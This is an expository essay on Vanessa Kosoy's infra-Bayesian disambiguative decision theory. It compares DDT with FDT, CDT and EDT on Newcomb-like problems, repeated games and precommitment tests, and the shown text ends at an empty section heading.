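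Suppose a DDT agent assigns a loss of 0 to winning the bet, 2/3 to declining and 1 to losing. Its belief contains no outcome in which it bets and wins, so either bet scores 1, declining scores 2/3, and the agent declines. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) also declines, because it treats its own bet as evidence that the bet will lose. Kosoy considers the cases where EDT fails more important.

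### Translating an FDT problem

To compare the theories, Kosoy starts from a problem in which K is known and builds a DDT belief from it. She takes the distributions K(π) for all the policies, and lets Θ be the smallest supracontribution that contains them. The highest expected loss then always occurs at one of the original distributions, so the rule becomes:

DDT score of π = maximum over π′ of Σₒ K(π′)(o) · 1[o in E_π] · L(o)

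We can read π′ as the policy a predictor expects. If the prediction is correct, π′ = π, nothing is deleted, and the sum is the loss an FDT agent would calculate. A policy's DDT score is therefore never lower than its FDT loss, and it is higher only when some false prediction would cause the agent a greater loss than the true one, even after allowing for the chance that the agent's behaviour contradicts the false prediction.

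This comparison treats FDT as the standard of correct choice, which is awkward for Kosoy because she thinks K has no strict meaning in general. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek likewise lists the lack of a theory of counterpossibles (suppositions that could not be true) among the challenges facing FDT. The comparison is still informative for problems where people agree on what K should be, as they mostly do for the standard problems. Kosoy has also proposed a comparison that doesn't use K, based on whether an agent would want to bind itself in advance.

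### Three classes of problem

Whether DDT and FDT agree depends on how outcomes that are consistent with one policy vary with another. Kosoy defines three conditions, including pseudocausality, which she now states in terms of K:

- A problem is formally causal if, for any two policies π and π′, K(π) and K(π′) give the same probabilities to outcomes consistent with both.
- It is pseudocausal if K(π′) = K(π) whenever K(π) gives E_π′ a probability of 1.
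- It is stable if there is an FDT-optimal policy π* such that every policy π for which K(π) gives E_π* a probability of 1 is also FDT-optimal.

Newcomb's problem is formally causal, even though it is the standard example of a problem that CDT gets wrong. Every outcome includes whether the agent took one box or two, so no outcome is consistent with both policies and the condition holds vacuously. The term "formally causal" describes only the pattern of outcomes and does not specify what causes what.

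XOR blackmail is not formally causal. An agent that gets no letter behaves the same whether it would pay or refuse, but it has termites if it would pay and none if it would refuse. The problem is still pseudocausal, like counterfactual mugging, because an agent with either policy sometimes gets the letter and then shows which policy it has.

Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal. If K(π) gives E_π′ a probability of 1, then all of K(π) lies among the outcomes consistent with both policies. K(π′) must match it there, and that already accounts for all the probability K(π′) has. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, because a policy that always looks like π* then has the same distribution as π* and is just as good. Kosoy's post has this second implication backwards. It says that stable problems are pseudocausal, but one of her own examples, a version of transparent Newcomb, is stable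 without being pseudocausal. (Some expositions of infra-Bayesianism use "pseudocausal" for the weaker condition that she calls stability.)

Kosoy considers pseudocausality a natural condition. A real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces, so if it observes something that should have had probability 0, it should conclude that it faces a different problem. This is a good reason not to worry about predictors who respond to behaviour in impossible situations. It is a weaker reason not to worry about very rare situations, which satisfy the condition but which a DDT agent can take a long time to handle correctly.

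### Where the four theories coincide

Kosoy's first three propositions say that CDT, EDT and DDT each agree with FDT in formally causal problems, but CDT needs an extra condition.

The distribution C(π, π′) describes a causal agent using two policies: π, the policy the agent actually has, and π′, the one it imagines adopting by intervention. A causal agent that is unsure what policy it has averages over π. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box according to π, and π′ determines only how many boxes the agent takes, so the causal agent two-boxes. Proposition 1 says that CDT agrees with FDT in a formally causal problem if C(π, π′) = K(π′), which means that the distribution depends only on the imagined policy. The usual causal reading of Newcomb's problem doesn't satisfy this condition, because the contents of the box depend on π.

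Proposition 2 is that EDT agrees with FDT if the problem is formally causal and has an extensive form. Kosoy needs the extensive form, a tree of decision points with the available actions at each, to apply EDT. The agent also needs probabilities for its own policies. At each decision point, it conditions on having reached that point and on the action it takes there.

By Proposition 3, DDT agrees with FDT in every formally causal problem. Suppose the agent's policy is π and the prediction is π′. DDT counts only outcomes consistent with both policies, which have the same probabilities under K(π′) as under K(π). Since losses are never negative, the loss from these outcomes can't exceed the total loss under K(π). The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, so the policy's DDT score equals its FDT loss.

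In this class, DDT also needs the least information. A causal agent needs to know what its intervention would leave unchanged, and an evidential agent needs the tree and beliefs about its own policy.

### Why repetition helps

Outside the formally causal class, a single round may not be enough. DDT can go wrong even in a pseudocausal problem, because if the agent has only a small chance of contradicting a false prediction, most of the loss from that prediction remains in the sum.

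Kosoy therefore considers repeated problems. The agent faces the same problem n times, can base its policy in each round on what happened in earlier rounds, and tries to minimise its average loss. Each round has its own prediction. If the agent contradicts a prediction in any round, the whole history is inconsistent, and DDT deletes the losses from every round.

She proves in Theorem 4 that, for every stable problem, DDT and FDT agree once the number of rounds is large enough. To see why, suppose the agent follows the optimal policy π* in every round. Whenever the predictor expects a worse policy, stability guarantees that the agent has some chance of proving the prediction false. Let q be the highest probability that the agent fails to do so in a round. If there are finitely many policies, q is less than 1. After k false predictions, at most a fraction qᵏ of the probability is left, while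 the false predictions have added at most k to the total loss. Further false predictions soon delete more loss than they add.

It follows from the definitions that false predictions can add at most q/(1 − q) to the total loss, however many rounds there are. If v is the average loss of the best policy according to FDT, repeating that policy has a DDT score of at most

v + q / ((1 − q) · n)

A DDT agent chooses a policy whose score is no higher than this, and the policy's FDT loss is no higher than its score. So as n grows, the agent's average loss approaches that of an FDT agent. When q is close to 1, the agent needs many rounds, which matches Kosoy's statement that problems close to being unstable need more repetition.

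She doesn't consider this much of a drawback, because a learning agent needs repetition anyway. She also believes, but doesn't prove, that the theorem still holds if the agent observes only part of what happened in earlier rounds. On AXRP in 2021, she claimed more broadly that infra-Bayesianism solves basically all paradoxes of this kind. The theorem makes that claim more precise, but it doesn't help an agent that faces a problem only once.

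### Three versions of transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb illustrates the stability requirement. The loss is 1 − payoff/$1,001,000, so a payoff of $1,001,000 gives a loss of 0, $1,000,000 gives 0.001, $1,000 gives 0.999, and $0 gives 1.

In the first version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take B alone if it sees that the box is empty. In the second, the usual version, she fills it if and only if she expects the agent to take B alone if it sees that the box is full. The third is like the second, except that she also fills the box 10% of the time when she expects the agent to take both boxes.

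To keep the problems small, Kosoy assumes that the agent takes both boxes whenever the predictor's decision doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Each version then has two policies, which differ only in whether the agent takes one box or both when the predictor's decision does depend on that choice.

| Version | Agent's policy | Loss if she predicts one-boxing | Loss if she predicts two-boxing | DDT score |
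|---|---|---|---|---|
| depends on empty box | one-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| depends on empty box | two-box | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| depends on full box | one-box | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| depends on full box | two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| full box, 10% noise | one-box | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| full box, 10% noise | two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 0.899 | 0.899 |

When the decision depends on the empty box, a DDT agent makes FDT's choice in a single round, since it can expose a false prediction by taking the empty box alone. The problem is not pseudocausal, because an agent with the one-boxing policy always finds the box full and takes both, as a two-boxer would with a full box. This resemblance is harmless because it is the agent with the better policy that behaves as one with the worse policy would. Stability rules out the reverse, in which an agent with a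 worse policy always behaves as an agent with the best policy would.

That reverse case occurs when the decision depends on the full box, and it produces the same tie. Repetition doesn't break the tie, because the predictor can wrongly predict two-boxing in every round without its error being exposed.

Kosoy says one can construct a variant in which a DDT agent does strictly worse than an FDT agent. One way is to let the agent leave with $2,000 before it sees the boxes. Leaving has a loss of 0.998, slightly below the worst-case loss of 0.999 for one-boxing, so the DDT agent leaves every time, while an FDT agent stays and collects $1,000,000.

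With 10% noise, one round still produces a tie. If the predictor takes a one-boxer for a two-boxer, the one-boxer finds the box empty 90% of the time, which contributes 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899, and DDT deletes the other 10%. A two-boxer also loses nothing in that 10%, because it gets $1,001,000. As with a finite Nirvana reward, exposing the predictor is worth no more than winning the largest prize.

Repeating the problem separates the two policies:

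| Number of rounds | Always one-boxing | Always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

Suppose the predictor wrongly expects two-boxing in all ten rounds. The chance that box B is empty every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In every other history, the one-boxer at some point finds box B full and takes only that box, and DDT deletes all ten rounds. This leaves 0.35 × 0.999, still about 0.35. Making only nine of the ten predictions false gives almost exactly the same figure. A two-boxer cannot escape its worst case in a comparable way, because the prediction that hurts it is true.

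After about 9,000 rounds, even one false prediction lowers the one-boxer's total. Its worst case is then that every prediction is correct, and its score equals its FDT loss.

This happens more slowly when there is less noise, and never happens when there is none. If she fills the box by accident only 1% of the time, the one-boxer's score takes about 100 rounds to fall to 0.37, close to its score after ten rounds with 10% noise.

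### Playing against one's own other choices

A predictor can also make an agent's payoff depend on what the agent would have done in another situation. Kosoy gives two examples. In both, Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result.

In the first, self-coordination, the agent then presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise they pay nothing. An FDT agent presses the same button, either A or B, whichever way the coin lands, and gets $4.

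A causal or evidential agent that has seen the coin has to estimate what it would have done on the other side. If it considers all nine policies equally likely, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to pressing A on the other side, so pressing A is worth 4 × 1/3 = $1.33 and it presses C. It would press A only if it were more than 75% confident that it would have pressed A on the other side. An agent that is nearly certain it presses C on both sides therefore keeps pressing C, which makes its belief about itself accurate. Kosoy calls this an equilibrium. The outcome resembles that of the reward learners that settle on a ratifiable policy worse than the best one.

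A DDT agent also presses C if it plays only once. On a scale where $4 is a loss of 0, $3 a loss of 0.25 and nothing a loss of 1, always pressing C scores 0.25 and always pressing A scores 0.5. The worst case for A is that Omega expects the agent to press A on one side of the coin and B on the other. If the coin lands on the side where Omega expects A, the agent gets nothing, and its behaviour fits the prediction. If it lands on the other side, the agent still presses A, which proves the prediction false.

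Each false prediction has only a 50% chance of surviving, so this worst case shrinks quickly. Over n rounds, always pressing A has a score of 0.5/n, which ties with always pressing C after two rounds and is better after three. DDT can still differ slightly from FDT. For example, an agent might press A in all three rounds of a game, except that it switches to C in the last if it has won the first two. Its worst case is the same as that of an agent that always presses A, so DDT doesn't rule it out, though the waste becomes negligible as a share of a long game.

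In Kosoy's second example, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against the move that Omega predicts it would have made had the coin landed the other way. She finds this more striking, because the other player is the same agent and FDT recommends cooperating whichever way the coin lands. A causal agent defects, because its move has no effect on the predicted one. Kosoy says an evidential agent also defects, whatever it believes about itself.

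Kosoy's verdict seems too strong for the evidential agent. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 49% to cooperating after both heads and tails, 49% to defecting after both, and 1% to each policy that cooperates after only one. Conditional on cooperating after heads, it is 98% confident that it would cooperate after tails. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, cooperating has an expected payoff of $980,000 and defecting about $21,000, so it cooperates. Kosoy's verdict does hold when the agent treats its choices after heads and tails as independent. The evidential agent's choice therefore depends on the probabilities it gives to its own policies, which EDT doesn't determine.

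A DDT agent doesn't need this self-knowledge, but it needs a second round. In one round, cooperating on both sides scores 0.5, because Omega might expect cooperation only on the side that comes up. Cooperating on one side and defecting on the other also scores 0.5. In two rounds, always cooperating scores 0.25, while the mixed policies still score 0.5 and always defecting still scores 0.999.

### The absent-minded driver

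The remaining example has no predictor. A driver will pass two intersections that look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. In the version that Aumann, Hart and Perry analysed, taking the first exit yields 0, taking the second yields 4, and driving past both yields 1. Always exiting therefore yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, but the driver does better than either by randomising.

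Policies in DDT are deterministic, so Kosoy gives the driver a coin toss to observe at each intersection. If he exits on heads and continues on tails, he takes the second exit a quarter of the time and drives past both a quarter of the time. His expected payoff is 4 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 1.25, the highest he can get with one fair coin per intersection.

The problem is formally causal, because any sequence of tosses and turns consistent with two policies has the same probability under both. Proposition 3 therefore implies that a DDT agent makes the same choice as an FDT agent in a single round.

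Kosoy's form of EDT doesn't apply, because the driver faces the same decision point twice and the problem has no tree of separate decisions. A driver using EDT would first need a theory of how likely he is to be at each intersection. A driver using CDT gets the right answer if he imagines changing his behaviour at both intersections together, but that restriction is an addition to CDT.

### The verdicts compared

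The table shows whether each theory leads to FDT's choice. The verdicts follow Kosoy's except for EDT in the prisoner's dilemma, for the reason given above. The number of rounds is how many it takes, with the losses used here, for repeating the best policy every round to have a lower DDT score than repeating any worse one.

| Problem | Class | CDT | EDT | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | formally causal | no | yes | yes, 1 round |
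| XOR blackmail | pseudocausal | yes | no | yes, 1 round |
| Counterfactual mugging | pseudocausal | no | no | yes, 1 round |
| Transparent Newcomb, depends on empty box | stable | no | undefined | yes, 1 round |
| Transparent Newcomb, depends on full box | not stable | no | undefined | no, a tie or worse |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box with noise | pseudocausal | no | no | yes, 2 rounds |
| Self-coordination | pseudocausal | depends on self-belief | depends on self-belief | yes, 3 rounds |
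| Prisoner's dilemma against oneself | pseudocausal | no | depends on self-belief | yes, 2 rounds |
| Absent-minded driver | formally causal | yes, with a restriction | undefined | yes, 1 round |

EDT is undefined in the two noiseless versions of transparent Newcomb because it must condition on an event with probability 0. For example, when the predictor's decision depends on the full box, no agent ever sees a full box and takes both, so EDT cannot calculate the expected utility of doing so.

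DDT does better than either of its older rivals on this list, but Kosoy chose the list, and the problems suit a theory designed to handle predictors. Anyone who thinks two-boxing is rational would also reject the standard of success, since answers are marked correct in the table when they agree with FDT.

### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding 1 to the loss in every outcome can change what a DDT agent does. It makes no difference to a causal, evidential or FDT agent, because every option becomes worse by the same amount.

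Take a single round of self-coordination. Always pressing A had a score of 0.5 and always pressing C had a score of 0.25, so the agent pressed C. Now add 1 to every loss:

1. If the agent always presses C, the worst case is a correct prediction, with a loss of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
2. If the agent always presses A and Omega predicts this correctly, the loss is 0 + 1 = 1.
3. If Omega wrongly expects A on one side and B on the other, half of the probability disappears in a contradiction, and the rest has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. The total is 0.5 × 2 = 1.
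4. Always pressing A therefore has a score of 1, which is lower than 1.25, so the agent presses A.

This happens because a deleted outcome still counts as a loss of 0 while every real outcome has become worse, which makes contradicting a prediction more valuable by comparison.

In transparent Newcomb with 10% noise, adding a constant of any size breaks the tie in favour of one-boxing. If the constant is 10, one-boxing scores 10.001 and two-boxing scores 10.899. These scores exceed 10 by exactly the losses that an FDT agent would calculate.

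Repetition works for the same reason. A contradiction in one round deletes a history, including the losses from all the other rounds. For any single round, those other losses act like a large constant, so a long game already includes the adjustment that gave the right result in a single round.

An engineer could try to exploit this by adding a huge constant and skipping the repetition. But learning theory generally requires losses to stay within fixed bounds, and rescaling the losses to fit between 0 and 1 then shrinks the differences the agent is trying to learn about to a tiny part of the range. Kosoy suspects that dependence on a constant is an unavoidable consequence of learning, but says she isn't ready to argue for this.

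### The idealised version

Kosoy also studied what happens as the constant grows without limit. She calls the result idealised disambiguative decision theory (IDDT). For a problem translated from FDT, the rule has two steps:

1. For each policy π, keep only those distributions in the belief that give E_π a probability of 1.
2. Choose the policy whose highest expected loss over the remaining distributions is lowest.

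A false prediction drops out entirely if the agent has any chance of contradicting it. An IDDT agent therefore needs no repetition, and adding a constant to every loss does not change its choice. Kosoy notes a connection with surmeasures, the earlier device that used infinitesimal probabilities to rule out false predictions.

By her Proposition 5, IDDT selects at least one policy in a stable problem, and every policy it selects is FDT-optimal. This is because the predictions that survive the first step for π* are all of optimal policies, so π* gets the lowest possible score, and no suboptimal policy can match it. In a pseudocausal problem, the two theories select exactly the same policies, because any prediction that survives the first step has the same distribution as the correct one, so a policy's IDDT score is its FDT loss.

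Although IDDT looks better than DDT in theory, Kosoy rejects it for learning agents because its choices depend discontinuously on probabilities. For example, in the version of transparent Newcomb where the agent can leave with $2,000, the predictor might fill the box by accident once in a billion rounds. A one-boxer then has a tiny chance of exposing a false prediction, so the IDDT agent ignores that prediction, stays and one-boxes. If the predictor never fills the box by accident, the first step doesn't eliminate the false prediction, and the agent leaves.

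A learner cannot tell from any finite record of observations whether the accident rate is one in a billion or exactly zero. However accurate its estimates become, an IDDT agent may therefore still mistake a zero rate for a positive one, or the reverse. A DDT agent's scores change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, so a good estimate is enough for it to choose nearly as well as an agent that knows the true rate. However, when accidents are as rare as one in a billion, the DDT agent needs on the order of a billion rounds before its worst case for one-boxing comes close to what one-boxing actually earns.

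## Which theory is better defined

DDT and FDT recommend the same choice in most of the standard problems, so their recommendations give little reason to prefer either theory. Kosoy prefers DDT because she thinks a learning agent can acquire the belief Θ that DDT uses. Nobody knows how an agent would acquire FDT's kernel K, or what would make a kernel correct.

### What each theory needs

A causal agent needs a model of which variables affect which. It also needs a belief about its own policy, because a predictor may already have responded to that policy. This belief can change while the agent deliberates, and CDT's advice can change with it, which is why Gallow calls orthodox CDT unstable in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. The causal model can also be disputed. Two causal agents facing the same boxes may choose differently if one suspects that it is the predictor's simulation,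 as in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

An agent that uses evidential decision theory (EDT) needs a joint probability distribution over outcomes and its own choices. EDT is undefined when it must condition on a choice with probability 0. This can happen even in the original Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT prescribes one-boxing there unless the agent is already certain that it will two-box. A learning agent moves towards that kind of certainty as it gets to know its own habits well.

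FDT always gives an answer once the agent has K, but K is large. An agent that might see any of ten observations and has two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and K must contain a distribution for each, although the agent follows only one policy at a time. Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, adds that a definition of K with arbitrary details would create another problem, since some versions of the theory require everyone to know that everyone else uses a sufficiently similar algorithm.

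A DDT agent needs only a single set Θ of measures over everything that might happen and a loss scale with a fixed zero. It forms the counterfactual for each policy by deleting the outcomes inconsistent with that policy, so it can score every policy, but some scores can be strange. Suppose Θ contains no outcome in which the agent one-boxes. Deletion then leaves nothing, one-boxing gets a loss of 0, and the agent one-boxes, which refutes its belief that it never would. EDT gives no answer in this case. Trying an action the agent was sure it would never take is a good way to learn if the action is safe, but a bad one if the action is something like stepping off a cliff, so a usable Θ has to contain outcomes for every policy.

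| Theory | What the agent needs | Where the theory fails to settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | a causal model and a belief about its own policy | where the advice changes during deliberation |
| EDT | a joint distribution over outcomes and its own choices | where a choice has probability 0 |
| FDT | K, with one distribution for each policy | only in ties, but no general rule determines K |
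| DDT | Θ, and losses with a fixed zero | only in ties |

FDT and DDT are therefore equally well defined once an agent has their inputs. A programmer who had K for some problem could write an FDT agent in a few lines. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to FDT with the advantage of being well-defined. The advantage is that the theory can run as code in an agent that learns from its environment, and the learning is the important part.

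### Why Kosoy won't separate learning from deciding

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent has a particular kind of model and ask how the agent should use it. In comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy called this approach confused. She argued that a kind of model is "only meaningful if it comes with an algorithm for how to learn" it. For example, saying that an agent has a graph of logical dependencies means very little unless some procedure can produce that graph from the agent's observations. Without such a procedure, no observation would count as evidence for or against any arrow in the graph.

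Chris Leong objected that people can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that the two are separate, because the model only has to work as an approximation. For example, calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, but a person can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible.

That seems a fair defence of studying CDT and EDT with hand-drawn models. It helps FDT less. One can check the volume of a sphere by filling it with water, but nobody has an independent way to check K against whatever it is supposed to approximate, except in simple problems where people already agree on the answer.

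### Newcomb's problem, round after round

Kosoy's main example is Newcomb's problem played repeatedly. In each round the agent takes one box or two, sees whether box B was full, and collects the money. It never sees the predictor at work. Suppose it considers three hypotheses:

- Matching: box B is full 99% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 1% of the time when it two-boxes.
- Coin: box B is full half the time, whatever the agent does.
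- Generous: box B is full 99% of the time, whatever the agent does.

With experience, an agent can quickly tell Matching from Coin. Each round in which the contents match the choice multiplies the odds in favour of Matching by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Ten such rounds multiply the odds by about 900, so an agent that initially thought Coin was a thousand times more likely would now consider the two almost equally likely.

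Separating Matching from Generous is harder for an agent that always one-boxes. Both hypotheses predict a full box 99% of the time when the agent one-boxes, so even a million such rounds leave their odds unchanged. Their predictions differ only for two-boxing. But if the agent came to favour Generous, it would take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Finding box B empty would then shift the odds towards Matching by a factor of 99. A mistaken belief in Generous corrects itself because Generous predicts a higher payoff from two-boxing than Matching does, which leads the agent to two-box and so test the belief.

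If a false hypothesis makes an untried action look bad, the agent avoids the action and doesn't get the evidence that would correct the hypothesis. Suppose the agent believes that if it ever two-boxes, the predictor will leave box B empty for good. If it acts on this belief, it never two-boxes, so it never learns that the belief is false. The belief does no harm here, because one-boxing is best anyway, but a similar belief about the better of two actions could greatly reduce the agent's reward.

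One hypothesis is that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and fills the box accordingly. Another is that taking one box makes the money appear. Both assign the same probability to every sequence of choices and contents, so the agent can't tell them apart by anything it does in this game. A causal agent two-boxes if it believes the first hypothesis and one-boxes if it believes the second, so CDT's recommendation depends on something the agent can't learn from experience. A reward learner doesn't have this problem. In Kosoy's description, it comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there, even though the "causal" relationships in its model are not physical ones.

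One could let the agent watch the predictor fill the box an hour before each choice. The agent would then know that its choice doesn't physically produce the money, and a causal agent would start taking both boxes. The money would still match the choice, so a reward learner would keep one-boxing and end up richer.

Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated game. This is too strong, because the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied learn to two-box against a predictor who knows only the probabilities of their actions. Kosoy later acknowledged that this version is harder. An agent would have trouble discovering such a predictor from experience, and a hypothesis describing the predictor would be complex and hard to learn.

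### Guarantees that experience can test

Repeated XOR blackmail shows how an agent with incomplete hypotheses can ignore a false claim that it never manages to refute. In each round a letter arrives or doesn't, the agent pays or doesn't, and the house turns out to have termites or not. Kosoy compares two hypotheses:

1. Termites strike with probability p, whatever happens with letters and payments. The hypothesis leaves open when letters arrive.
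2. If the agent pays after getting a letter, the house has no termites. This hypothesis also leaves open when letters arrive.

Paying does not physically prevent termites, but every observation fits the claim that it does, since a letter followed by payment always means a sound house. An ordinary learner would act on that claim and pay. An infra-Bayesian agent compares what each hypothesis guarantees. With p = 1% and the usual costs, the fixed-rate hypothesis guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000 a round if the agent refuses. Under the claim about paying, the loss could be $1,000,000 every round, because letters might never arrive and termites might come every time. The agent therefore refuses.

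Kosoy's fixed-rate hypothesis has to be about the overall rate of termites. If it were about the rate after a letter, experience would refute it, because an agent that gets a letter and refuses always finds termites. One can also make the rival hypothesis more specific. If it correctly predicts that an agent who pays will get a letter in 99% of rounds, it guarantees an average loss of $10,990, which is still worse than $10,000. If it predicts a letter in every round, it implies a loss of only $1,000, but the first round without a letter will refute it.

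Kosoy had more trouble with counterfactual mugging. She wrote in 2019 that learning with incomplete hypotheses fails there, because no available hypothesis could represent Omega as responding to what the agent would have done had the coin landed differently. She was unsure how any agent could learn this from observation. She suggested letting the agent commit itself before the toss, so that it could see whether Omega's payments varied with its commitments. Abram Demski asked whether an agent might make stupid commitments early on and ruin itself permanently, and Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time.

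The theory she and Appel published a year later enlarged the set of hypotheses to cover Omega's prediction of the agent's policy. The agent can now consider the hypothesis that always paying after tails will earn it $4,950 a round on average, and test this by paying for a while and seeing what happens after heads. It still can't test whether it would have received a particular $10,000 if it had been disposed to refuse in that round, but it can do well without knowing this, as long as the guarantee holds.

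Demski agreed with Kosoy that one shouldn't separate learning from deciding, but he pressed her on predictors that are much weaker than the agent and learn from its past choices. An agent that cares little about later rounds, or expects never to meet a predictor again, has no reason to build a reputation, so it two-boxes, and even a weak predictor can predict this. The agent would have preferred to be a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy replied that an agent with such short-sighted preferences should two-box, and she asked how it could know that the predictor would be right in a first encounter. She argued that it would have learned to one-box if it had met many such predictors, and that otherwise the person who wrote the problem had simply assumed the predictor would be right.

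Kosoy's question is a good one, but it shows the limit of her argument. FDT's defenders want a theory that covers a single encounter between an agent and a predictor that has read the agent's program. Demski suggested that an agent could practise by reasoning about smaller problems of the same kind, which would make even a single encounter one of a series. Kosoy now values this suggestion more, although she says she has only vague ideas about how an agent could learn what a program's source code implies about its behaviour.

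### Does a learned belief still depend on K?

FDT's defenders can answer that a causal agent also has to learn its model, and that the robot playing against its own simulation might more easily learn a model like FDT's. Kosoy's own view of causal learning supports them. Pearl's methods for learning causal structure rely on interventions, but when a predictor is present, the agent's choice doesn't count as an intervention, because whatever produces the choice also shapes the prediction. She says it is unclear which learning agent, if any, counts as a CDT agent.

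This makes FDT as well defined as CDT, but not as well defined as DDT. A more direct objection to Kosoy is that her comparison builds the belief Θ from K, so if K has no strict meaning, neither does Θ.

An agent that learns its belief can avoid part of this objection. It starts with many hypotheses and drops those that its observations contradict, so it doesn't need a finished K to translate into Θ. Someone still has to write down the initial hypotheses, and a hypothesis about a predictor still has the form of K, since it specifies how the world would respond to each policy. But none of them has to be the single correct account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. An FDT agent can go wrong if K is mistaken about a policy the agent never follows, whereas a DDT agent whose learning succeeds gets at least what some true hypothesis guarantees, even if its other hypotheses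 are wrong about such policies.

Learning Θ from experience only partly avoids this difficulty. If a problem occurs once and resembles nothing the agent has met, as in MacAskill's bomb, the agent has to take Θ from a description of the problem, just as an FDT agent takes K. The theorem that the two theories agree after enough repetition also refers to K, so anything unclear about K makes the theorem unclear too.

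### Would the agent want to tie its own hands?

Kosoy anticipated the objection that she measures theories against an ill-defined standard, and in a follow-up to her comparison she proposed a test that doesn't use that standard. The test is whether an agent that follows a theory would want to commit in advance to ignoring the theory's recommendations.

A precommitment game adds an earlier choice to a decision problem. The agent can either bind itself to a policy and make no further decisions, or stay free and decide later. A theory is precommitment-stable in the game if staying free is among the options the theory ranks best. The definition of this test doesn't use logical counterfactuals, because the agent evaluates binding itself by its own theory.

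Kosoy states the following results without proof:

- EDT is stable in every formally causal precommitment game.
- CDT is stable if the choice to bind directly affects nothing except the agent's own later decisions and the actions that result. (She withdrew an earlier version of this result after finding a problem in how she had described causal agents.)
- IDDT, the idealised version of DDT, is stable in every pseudocausal precommitment game.

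She thinks a similar result for plain DDT in repeated games should be straightforward, but she hasn't written it out. The table below shows what a contract would be worth to each kind of agent in one problem, assuming the predictor takes the contract into account.

| Agent | Problem and contract | Average result if bound | Average result if free | Most it would pay for the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
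| EDT | XOR blackmail: refuse to pay | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | $990 |
| CDT | Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy: one-box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| IDDT | counterfactual mugging: pay after tails | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |

XOR blackmail isn't formally causal, so the result for EDT doesn't cover it. A free evidential agent knows that it will pay if a letter arrives, and would rather stop itself from paying. In Newcomb's problem, the contract changes the prediction as well as the agent's action, so the condition for CDT fails. The IDDT agent pays Omega with or without a contract.

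The test can also distinguish a predictor from a mere correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal agent that faces Newcomb's problem and then a case in which a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Before either process is complete, someone offers the agent one contract to one-box and another to give up smoking. It signs the first because signing makes the million much more likely, and rejects the second because not smoking wouldn't remove the lesion. It endorses FDT's answer in both problems without using K.

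To compare theories on the same game, Kosoy translates games for evidential and causal agents into games for DDT. Whenever her conditions guarantee that EDT or CDT is stable, plain DDT is also stable in the translated game, without repetition. Because the translations start from the evidential or causal agent's own beliefs, this comparison is less open to the charge of circularity than her original one.

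DDT still fails the test in some games. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, a DDT agent without a contract has a worst case of $1,000 and can do no better than a tie. The agent would sign a contract to leave the $1,000 beside a full box, because it can see itself sign, and signing rules out the prediction that it would take both.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a theory is good. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the options were "decline" and "sign", an agent with this rule would decline every contract and so pass the test, but it would make terrible decisions. Stability matters only for a theory that also responds sensibly to payoffs. Even then, Schwarz would deny that wanting to be bound to an action shows the action is rational when the time comes.

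### Commitment instead of rational choice

Someone who agrees with Schwarz can still find a use for FDT. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that FDT's defenders have been studying something other than rational choice, something he compares to cooperating with one's past self. Everyone agrees that an agent that can commit to refusing blackmail before the blackmailer makes her prediction should do so. Schmied imagines an agent that makes one general commitment, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This agent acts as FDT prescribes. It refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver who rescued it from the desert, and takes the box with the bomb. It can admit that taking that box is irrational at that moment and still take it, because it is being loyal to a plan that was worth making.

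This framing makes FDT's verdicts seem much less paradoxical, and an engineer might not care whether the result is called rationality or commitment. Critics on the other side think it concedes too much by accepting that the agent acts irrationally before anyone has shown that a better account of rationality is impossible. Schmied himself thinks the framing ultimately fails.

The idea of commitment also doesn't solve the problem of K. A participant in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been treating FDT as "updateless CDT". On that reading, an agent uses its original beliefs to evaluate whole policies by what having each one would cause. Commitment explains why an agent would keep using its original beliefs for this after learning more, but not how to work out what would happen under each policy. Schmied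 agrees that an agent still needs the correct counterfactuals, for example when it deals with someone similar but not identical to itself.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy shows the difference. Suppose a CDT agent's copy already exists in a separate room, and someone offers the agent a contract to cooperate. Signing wouldn't cause the copy to sign, so the agent calculates that the contract would cost it $1,000 and bring it nothing. It turns the contract down, and so does the copy. CDT therefore passes Kosoy's test even though both agents defect, whereas two FDT agents would cooperate.

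## What such agents can provably learn, and the computation it takes

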